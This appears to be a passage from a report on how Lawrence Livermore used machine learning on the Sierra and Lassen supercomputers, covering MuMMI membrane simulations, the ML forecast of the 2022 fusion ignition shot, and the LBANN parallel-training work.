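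*A Massively Parallel Infrastructure for Adaptive Multiscale Simulations* (Di Natale, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuMMI, software that connected a coarse simulation to many detailed ones. The coarse model treated the membrane as a flat sheet one micrometer square. It tracked the concentrations of eight kinds of lipid on the inner side and six on the outer, and represented each of 300 RAS proteins as a single particle.

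Every 150 seconds the model produced a snapshot, and MuMMI cut out a patch 30 nanometers across under each protein. Each patch consisted of 14 lipid concentrations on a five-by-five grid, or 350 numbers. An autoencoder reduced these to 15 numbers, placing patches with similar lipids close together. MuMMI then ranked the patches by their distance from those it had already simulated in detail, with the most unusual first. Choosing patches at random would have used most of the computer's time on common arrangements. A waiting patch could only become less unusual as more simulations started, so MuMMI could safely discard the lowest-ranked ones. It kept about 50,000 patches and took 14 seconds to rank them again.

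The CPUs first converted each patch's concentrations into about 140,000 particles, most of which represented small groups of atoms. This took about 90 minutes. When a GPU became free, MuMMI gave it the next patch that was ready, and the GPU could simulate about a microsecond of the patch's behavior per day. Every two hours, MuMMI collected measurements of how lipids gathered around the proteins and used them to correct the coarse model. Because the selection favored rare patches, MuMMI gave common ones more weight to avoid biasing the correction.

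The team ran MuMMI on up to 4,000 of Sierra's nodes, though a typical run used 2,040 for a day. The coarse model produced about two million patches, and MuMMI simulated 119,686 of them for an average of 1.7 microseconds each. This took 5.6 million GPU-hours, equivalent to using all of Sierra for 13 and a half days. Simulating every patch for one microsecond would have taken the whole machine nearly four months.

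During these runs, all the GPUs ran the molecular simulations in double precision. A network that the team had trained beforehand did the ranking on CPU cores. This ranking determined what Sierra calculated, but the machine learning used hardly any of the machine's computing power and did not depend on the V100's tensor cores.

The first findings were that the lipids around RAS affected its position and its tendency to cluster. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which took part, the full biological paper appeared in January 2022 and confirmed that RAS's behavior depends on the lipids. It is less certain how much the network helped, since the 2019 paper has no comparison run with randomly chosen patches. Di Natale and colleagues also expected the method to apply to fields such as climate and materials science, but adapting it proved slow. *Machine Learning-driven Multiscale MD Workflows*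 (2025) describes MuMMI as still designed specifically for RAS and its partner protein RAF, and offers a simplified version for other researchers to adapt.

### Predicting fusion ignition

Cognitive simulation could also combine simulations with past experiments to forecast the next one. On December 5, 2022, NIF delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. It was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser supplied. Days earlier, a Livermore team had predicted that this result was more likely than not.

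Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues explain the method in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiment* (2023). An earlier design had produced 1.35 megajoules in August 2021, but attempts to repeat it gave widely varying results, partly because no two capsules are identical. The team used eight numbers to describe what could go wrong, including lopsided compression, poor timing and capsule material mixing into the fuel. They ran about 30,000 HYDRA simulations with different values for these numbers and trained a neural network to predict the simulation results.

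They then worked backward from each real experiment to find which values could explain its measurements. This takes about a million trials, far too many for HYDRA but easy for the network. The August shot and its repeats showed how much the eight numbers varied from shot to shot.

For the December experiment, designers led by Annie Kritcher had used conventional simulations to choose a thicker capsule and a more energetic laser pulse. The machine-learning team could have as little as two weeks to make a forecast, which was not enough time to run another 30,000 simulations. They ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and adjusted the existing network to fit the new design, a technique called transfer learning. They then assumed that the new design would be subject to the same variations as the old one and calculated how often it would still ignite.

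Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the chance of ignition as 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the 2021 design. A later study in *Science*, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), puts it above 70 percent. Digital Watch's *Scientists used AI model to anticipate fusion success ahead of experiment* reports the figure as about 74 percent. Mindplex's *A new AI model for nuclear fusion predictions*, a weaker source, adds that the model used 150,000 simulations and gave the earlier design a 0.5 percent chance.

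| Account | 2021 design | December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| Spears and colleagues, 2025, as reported in the press | 0.5% | about 74% |

These figures appear to come from different versions of the model, since they are based on different numbers of simulations. The figure of about 50 percent best reflects what Livermore expected, because the team showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. In all three versions, the new design was much more likely to ignite. The team also correctly predicted a yield of two to three times the 2021 record.

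A single success is weak evidence for a 50 percent forecast, because a failure would have fit the forecast equally well. Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, likewise said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues later compared the model with further shots of the same design and considered its predictions validated. They also used it to compare untested designs.

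The laboratory says this research used Sierra, Lassen, four other Livermore systems and Trinity at Los Alamos, but doesn't say how much each contributed. insideHPC's *Due Credit* (2022) names Sierra and Jade, an older CPU-only machine, as the two computers used for the ignition research in general. Sierra's clearest contribution was to the conventional simulations. NVIDIA's *Fusion Reaction* reports that the largest 3D runs used about half of Sierra, while each of the many small runs needed a single node for half a day.

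### The difficulties Neely named

Neely warned in 2019 that methods from the technology industry would not transfer easily to science. A network that only imitates examples can give an answer in which mass or energy appears from nowhere. *Deep learning for physics*, a 2018 Livermore talk, described one remedy, which is to penalize a network during training whenever its output breaks a physical rule. The penalty makes violations smaller and rarer, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rule in cases it has never seen.

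Data can also be scarce. NIF runs only about ten full-scale fuel experiments a year, and a detailed simulation may need too much computing power to repeat thousands of times. Transfer learning was the most successful solution in both the opacity work and the ignition forecast. It works best when the new problem resembles the old one, as the 2022 capsule resembled the 2021 capsule.

Scientists also need to know why a network gives a particular answer. *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models in Scientific Applications* (2019) developed tools for exploring what such networks had learned and tried them on a fusion surrogate and the RAS patches. These tools help an expert find the conditions in which a network does badly, but they do not provide a physical explanation.

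Neely stressed validation most. A surrogate can match its simulations perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because the simulations are imperfect. *Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations* (2020) addressed how well a surrogate matches its simulations by estimating the uncertainty in the predictions of a network trained on 92,630 fusion simulations. Only experiments can show how well the simulations match reality, and while fusion researchers can fire the laser again, weapons designers cannot test a complete weapon.

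### What is public about classified Sierra

Neely said in 2019 that Livermore was preparing a cognitive simulation plan for itself and the NNSA, and that Sierra would let it "research and explore" the possibilities. The laboratory later confirmed that Sierra ran cognitive simulation for fusion, and said that the ignition result supported using the method in stockpile stewardship. Kustowski and colleagues also list stewardship as a possible application. UC Santa Barbara describes a 2026 public research project in a related area, machine-learned NLTE physics, that is connected with Livermore's weapons physics awards to universities.

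Livermore used neural networks on Sierra in its fusion work, but whether weapons designers also did so is not public. None of these accounts identifies a weapons code that used a neural network on Sierra, states how much of the machine's time went to machine learning, or indicates whether any such result affected a judgment about a weapon.

### AI on the NNSA's newer machines

Livermore has been more open about AI on El Capitan. The laboratory's *LLNL caps SC25 with HPC leadership, major science advances and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a way to accelerate high-performance computing, not replace it. One of its examples is a protein-structure program that finished an eight-day computation in about 11 hours on El Capitan. The University of Notre Dame's *Harnessing exascale and machine learning to advance fusion energy science* reports that the IceCap project for fusion design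 combines a neural network for atomic physics with the models of shot-to-shot variation. Both projects continue the work described above.

Language models can also help set up simulations. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes a system in which a designer types a request in ordinary English and AI agents write the input files for MARBL, a newer Livermore physics code. Someone has to check what the model wrote, which is another form of the explanation problem. A Livermore team led by Harshitha Menon is studying whether language models that write code for supercomputers understand ideas such as parallelism and correctness.

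In July 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced plans for two supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin processors. They are due to be fully operational in 2027 and 2028. The agency expects them to run conventional simulations and agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said they would help cut discovery time "from months to minutes", but the announcement gives no example of a calculation that would speed up this much. Galen Shipman, the chief architect of such systems at Los Alamos, credited the improvements in speed and efficiency to a focus on fast memory and support for complex applications.

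## Lassen, and training neural networks across many processors

Livermore used Lassen, Sierra's unclassified companion, for much of its published work on training large neural networks. Each Lassen node had two Power9 CPUs and four V100 GPUs, the same as a Sierra node, so a method developed on one machine could run on the other with little change.

### A smaller Sierra on an open network

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) page *Lassen* lists 795 nodes, 3,168 GPUs and a peak of 23 petaflops, just under a fifth of Sierra's peak. At four GPUs per node, 792 of the nodes had GPUs, which matches the number in LLNL's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*. Some papers from 2019 give 650 nodes because they describe the machine before an upgrade. HPCwire's *LLNL's Lassen Supercomputer Leaps to No. 10 on TOP500 List* (2019) reports that the upgrade raised Lassen's Linpack score from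 15.4 to 18.2 petaflops. That 18 percent increase is roughly what 140 more nodes would provide.

The laboratory classes Lassen as a CORAL-1 machine. The weapons program shared it with Livermore's institutional computing program, which serves the rest of the laboratory. Outside collaborators could buy time on the institutional machines, according to LLNL's *LC facilities resources*. Machine Design's *Introducing Sierra, the World's Third-Fastest Supercomputer* lists Lassen's intended research areas, including cancer drugs, traumatic brain injury, seismology, climate and astrophysics. An ordinary job could use up to 256 nodes for 12 hours.

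Lassen suited research on training methods because it was unclassified. University researchers seldom have the clearances that a classified network requires, and several of the people who did this work on Lassen came from the universities of Illinois and Maryland. They could also test their methods on public data and share the code. Livermore could still publish work done on Sierra. In 2020, after Sierra had moved to classified work, a team trained a neural network on nearly the whole machine and described the results at a public conference.

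### The Livermore Brain

Livermore was training large neural networks on GPUs before it had Sierra or Lassen. Around 2014, Barry Chen began a three-year project called the Livermore Brain, with money from the laboratory's internal research fund. Chen's final report, *The Livermore Brain* (2016), explains that the most successful image-recognition networks learned from images that people had labeled. Cameras produced images much faster than people could label them, and some of the laboratory's images were too sensitive or too specialized to send to outside labelers. Chen's team wanted networks that could learn from unlabeled images.

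Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) started from a well-known Google experiment in which a network learned to recognize faces and cats from unlabeled YouTube images. Livermore's version, described in *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, had 15 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and trained on 99.2 million photographs from Flickr. A typical model took up more than 40 gigabytes, but each GPU in Livermore's Edge cluster had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team spread the network over 98 nodes with one GPU each. Training took eight days.

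Some of the network's units came to respond to aircraft, buildings or text, although it was trained without labels for them. Ni and colleagues called this a snapshot of work in progress. They judged the network by looking at the images that activated particular units most strongly. This shows that the network had learned patterns, but not how useful they were. Chen's group got more practical results by taking networks already trained on labeled consumer photographs and adapting them to count cars from above and to find damage in the optics of the National Ignition Facility.

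Yahoo released the Flickr collection in June 2014, and the paper appeared in February 2015. So some people at Livermore were using GPUs for deep learning at about the time the laboratory chose IBM's GPU design for Sierra. Chen saw uses for the work in areas such as nuclear nonproliferation rather than weapons simulation, and the CORAL test programs included nothing like it.

The Livermore Brain's first software, adapted from a Stanford program, could not use more than 100 nodes well. It fed in images one after another and divided the work according to the size of the image, so each additional node had less to do. The team so wrote the Livermore Big Artificial Neural Network toolkit, or LBANN, which loads its training data through many nodes at once. LBANN also uses Elemental, a library that spreads large matrices over many nodes.

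A second project, led by Brian Van Essen, turned the prototype into a fuller open-source toolkit and ran it on 192 nodes of another Livermore cluster. Most public toolkits at the time were designed for the GPUs inside a single node. Van Essen expected that LBANN's system for exchanging data between nodes would be critical on machines like Sierra.

### Dividing up the work of training

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The network makes predictions for a small batch of examples, and the software calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the errors. It averages these changes over the batch, adjusts the parameters and goes on to the next batch.

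The simplest way to use several GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes a share of each batch, so with four GPUs and a batch of 256 examples, each handles 64. The GPUs then combine the changes they calculate and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. They exchange one number for every parameter at every step, but otherwise work independently.

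Data parallelism requires a network that fits on one GPU and a batch large enough to divide among the GPUs. Larger batches can keep more GPUs busy, but beyond some size the network learns less from each example. For the image-recognition network ResNet-50, earlier researchers had found that errors began to rise when batches exceeded about 8,000 images.

Model parallelism divides the network instead. GPT-2, a language model, needed 84 gigabytes for training, more than the combined memory of five V100s (Nichols, Singh and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey and Empirical Evaluation of Parallel Deep Learning Frameworks*). One approach splits the calculation inside each layer, so the GPUs must exchange results at every layer. The other gives each GPU a few consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its results to the next. This needs less communication, but the later GPUs are idle at the start of each batch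 and the earlier ones run out of work before the end.

Nichols and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested several toolkits on up to 64 of Lassen's GPUs. Data parallelism scaled best when the network fit on one GPU. Splitting layers stopped helping once the work extended beyond a single node, and communication reached 52.5 percent of the running time on 16 GPUs. For networks too big for one GPU, they recommended splitting layers among the GPUs of a node, which share a fast NVLink connection, and using data parallelism between nodes.

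LBANN performed much like the data-parallel tool in PyTorch, the popular deep-learning software, and networks learned at almost the same rate with either one. The Maryland team also had trouble building LBANN on a second supercomputer. Researchers with a conventional network therefore had little reason to switch to it. The case for LBANN was stronger for scientific problems that the usual tools handled badly, and Livermore published two examples in 2019.

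### Splitting one image among several GPUs

One of these problems was predicting when a simulation's mesh would tangle, as Neely had proposed. In *Improving Strong-Scaling of CNN Training by Exploiting Finer-Grained Parallelism*, Dryden, Maruyama and colleagues (2019) treated the state of a fluid-dynamics simulation as an image. The network classified each pixel by whether the mesh there needed smoothing.

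These pictures had 18 channels, which held physical quantities and measures of mesh quality, compared with the three color channels of an ordinary photograph. The larger ones were 2,048 pixels on each side and took up 288 megabytes each, about 500 times as much as a typical training photograph. Training also required storing the intermediate results of every layer until the network's corrections had been calculated. Even a single picture of this size and its intermediate results needed more than a V100's 16 gigabytes of memory, so data parallelism could not help.

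Dryden and colleagues extended LBANN to split each picture into pieces and give each to a different GPU. They used a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a picture and calculates each new value from a pixel and its neighbors. With a filter three pixels wide, a GPU can process the inside of its piece alone, but along the edges it needs a strip one pixel wide from the neighboring pieces. Each GPU worked on the inside of its piece while waiting for these strips. The result was the same as on one GPU, apart from small rounding differences. Fluid-dynamics codes exchange edge values between blocks of space in the same way, and the team drew on its experience with such programs.

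The team ran the method on up to 512 of Lassen's nodes, or 2,048 GPUs. These are the times for one training step with a batch of four pictures:

| GPUs per picture | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Speedup | 2,048 × 2,048 pixels | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.403 s | 1 | does not fit | |
| 2 | 0.200 s | 2.0 | 0.249 s | 1 |
| 4 | 0.121 s | 3.3 | 0.123 s | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.091 s | 4.4 | 0.090 s | 2.8 |
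| 16 | 0.066 s | 6.1 | 0.066 s | 3.8 |

The gains were close to ideal at first but shrank once a picture was split across more than one node. For the smaller pictures, sixteen GPUs were only six times as fast as one, because each GPU had little to calculate and some edge values had to cross the slower network between nodes. At full scale, with 128 of the smaller pictures on 2,048 GPUs, the speedup from using sixteen GPUs per picture fell to 4.5 times.

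The method helped less with ordinary photographs. Doubling the number of GPUs made training ResNet-50 about 1.4 times faster, and quadrupling it made training at most 1.8 times faster. Most of that network's layers work on small images, so there is little to divide among the GPUs.

Different layers can also work best with different divisions, but rearranging the data between them takes time. The team wrote a program that estimates how long each layer would take under each possible division and how long switching between divisions would take, then looks for the fastest combination of divisions for the whole network. They did not need it for the main timings, which used one division throughout.

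The team timed the mesh network on artificial data and did not report how well it predicted tangling. They described it as a proof of concept. It showed that Livermore could train a network on images this large, but did not show that a trained network would prevent simulations from crashing.

### A tournament between networks

In the other 2019 paper, *Parallelizing Training of Deep Generative Models on Massive Scientific Datasets*, Jacobs, Van Essen and colleagues worked with a very large number of small examples. They wanted a surrogate model for fusion experiments that would predict both measurements and X-ray images. A detailed simulation could take thousands of CPU-hours, so they used JAG, a simplified model of the last stage of a capsule's implosion that runs in a few CPU-seconds. The network could learn only what JAG contained, so it could not replace one trained on more detailed simulations.

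Each JAG run started from five numbers describing the strength of the laser drive and the shape of the capsule. It produced 15 measurements and 12 small images. The team trained on 10 million simulations and kept another million for testing, although the paper's summary mentions "tens of millions." The training set had 120 million images and took up about two terabytes.

The surrogate was a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces results for a given set of inputs and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real simulation results. The generator learns to produce results that the discriminator classifies as real. The team added a third network that predicted the five inputs from the results, which made the generator less likely to produce plausible images that did not match its inputs.

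Data parallelism alone soon stopped paying off. On a tenth of the data, 16 GPUs were 9.4 times as fast as one, which is 58 percent of the ideal. The team therefore stopped at 16 GPUs per network and trained many networks at once, using a method called Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom:

1. LBANN divides the GPUs into groups called trainers, usually with 16 GPUs on four nodes, and gives each an equal share of the simulations.
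2. Each trainer starts its own network with different initial parameters and trains it on its own share, without waiting for the others.
3. At set intervals, LBANN pairs up the trainers at random. The two in each pair send each other copies of their generators but keep their own discriminators.
4. Each trainer tests both generators on a separate set of tournament data, with its own discriminator as the judge. It keeps the better one and discards the other.
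5. Training resumes, and a generator that has moved to a new trainer now learns from a different share of the simulations.

A generator that survives many rounds has probably trained on many shares of the data, even though no trainer held all of it. Trainers communicate only during the rounds, and only in pairs, so adding more of them adds little overhead. Google DeepMind developed a similar contest at about the same time to find good training settings, but without dividing the data.

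Reading the data was nearly as difficult as training on it. The simulations were stored in 10,000 files, in the order the team had explored the inputs, so reading a random batch could require opening many files. LBANN avoided this by keeping the data in the nodes' ordinary memory and passing examples between nodes as needed. On a tenth of the data, this made training 7.7 times faster with one GPU and 1.3 times faster with 16. *Accelerating Data Loading in Deep Neural Network Training* (2019) addressed the same bottleneck, using up to 1,024 of Lassen's GPUs. Its test data included about 7 million files from MuMMI, the cell-membrane project that had used Sierra.

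The largest tournament also ran on Lassen, with 64 trainers on 256 nodes, or 1,024 GPUs. It processed the full set of simulations 70.2 times as fast as a single trainer, more than the ideal 64 times. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the excess to the larger total memory. But the single trainer may have been at a disadvantage. Four nodes did not have enough memory for all the data, so the team spread the single trainer's 16 GPUs over 16 nodes, where they had to communicate over the network instead of NVLink. The comparison measures the trainers' combined processing speed, not how long a network took to reach a given accuracy.

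After the same number of steps per trainer, larger tournaments produced generators with lower errors on the million test simulations than a single trainer did, but 64 trainers also do 64 times as much work in those steps. A fairer test compared the tournament with the same number of networks trained on equal shares of the data but never exchanged. The tournament's best network had lower errors every time, and its lead grew as the number of trainers increased and the shares got smaller. Both sides had the same number of steps and the same memory, so the exchanges themselves must have helped. The team showed these gains in graphs and gave no overall figure for the improvement.

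### Training on nearly all of Sierra

In 2020 the same group used LBANN to look for drugs against COVID-19, this time on Sierra. Their network was an autoencoder that took each molecule as a string of characters and compressed it into a list of numbers. Software can alter the numbers for a promising molecule, or mix those of two, and the network then converts the result into a new molecule. LLNL describes repeating this for hundreds of generations, scoring the new molecules and keeping the best each time. A network trained on more kinds of molecules should produce more varied ones.

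*Enabling Rapid COVID-19 Small Molecule Drug Design Through Scalable Deep Learning* (Jacobs, Moon and colleagues, 2020) reports training the network on 1.613 billion compounds in 23 minutes. The run used 4,160 of Sierra's 4,320 nodes, or 16,640 GPUs, and achieved up to 97.7 percent of the ideal speedup. Like the tournament, the method did not require synchronizing the whole machine.

In its publicity, the laboratory says that training time fell from a day to 23 minutes, but the earlier method trained on only one million compounds in that day. The new run handled about 1,600 times as much data in about a sixtieth of the time. Some of this improvement came from the software and some from using nearly all of one of the world's fastest computers, and the two training times don't show how much each contributed.

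The run reached 318 petaflops, about two and a half times Sierra's double-precision peak, because it used the tensor cores' 16-bit arithmetic. The team puts this at 17.1 percent of the half-precision peak, which implies that they used the lower of NVIDIA's two figures for the V100, 112 teraflops. With the higher figure, 125 teraflops, it is about 15 percent. Most of the tensor cores' theoretical capacity went unused, even though the job was well suited to them.

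Thomas (2020), in *Model for COVID-19 drug discovery a Gordon Bell finalist*, reports that the work was a finalist for a special Gordon Bell Prize in supercomputing, which recognized both computing performance and contributions to understanding COVID-19. The training run did not produce a drug. The team planned to add the network to its design loop, and chemists would still have to make and test any proposed compounds.

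### The Cerebras chip and Lassen's last years

Livermore also tried adding a processor made only for neural networks. In August 2020 it connected Lassen to a CS-1, a computer from the Silicon Valley company Cerebras. The CS-1 contains a single chip with 1.2 trillion transistors. Manufacturers normally cut a disk of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from each wafer.

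Cerebras's wafer-sized chip could have an advantage over the V100 because of the difficulties Livermore's researchers had met on Lassen. When a network is spread over many GPUs, the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, and the exchanges are slowest between nodes. A wafer-sized chip can keep more of the work on one piece of silicon, so data travels a shorter distance. Cerebras could also devote its whole chip to machine learning, while the V100 had to provide double-precision arithmetic for simulations as well.

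SiliconANGLE's *LLNL beefs up its Lassen supercomputer with the world's largest processor* (2020) gives cognitive simulation as the purpose of adding the CS-1, including work on fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility. The natural arrangement would be to run the physics on Lassen's GPUs and the neural network on the CS-1. But if the simulation needed the network at every time step, data would have to travel to the CS-1 and back each time. A faster chip would help only if it saved more time than these transfers took.

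LLNL claimed to be the first institution to integrate the CS-1 with a large-scale supercomputer. SiliconANGLE also called Lassen the first supercomputer to combine AI technology with simulation, which is too broad because MuMMI had already combined the two on Sierra.

Lassen had fallen to 26th in the world rankings by the time of the Maryland tests, and Livermore retired it along with Sierra in 2025. Its users could move to Tuolumne, an unclassified relative of El Capitan with a peak of 288 petaflops, more than twelve times Lassen's. Tuolumne has AMD chips, so the laboratory provided its own optimized versions of PyTorch for these machines. For people who still wanted NVIDIA hardware, Gonsiorowski listed Matrix, an unclassified cluster of 28 nodes with four newer H100 GPUs in each.
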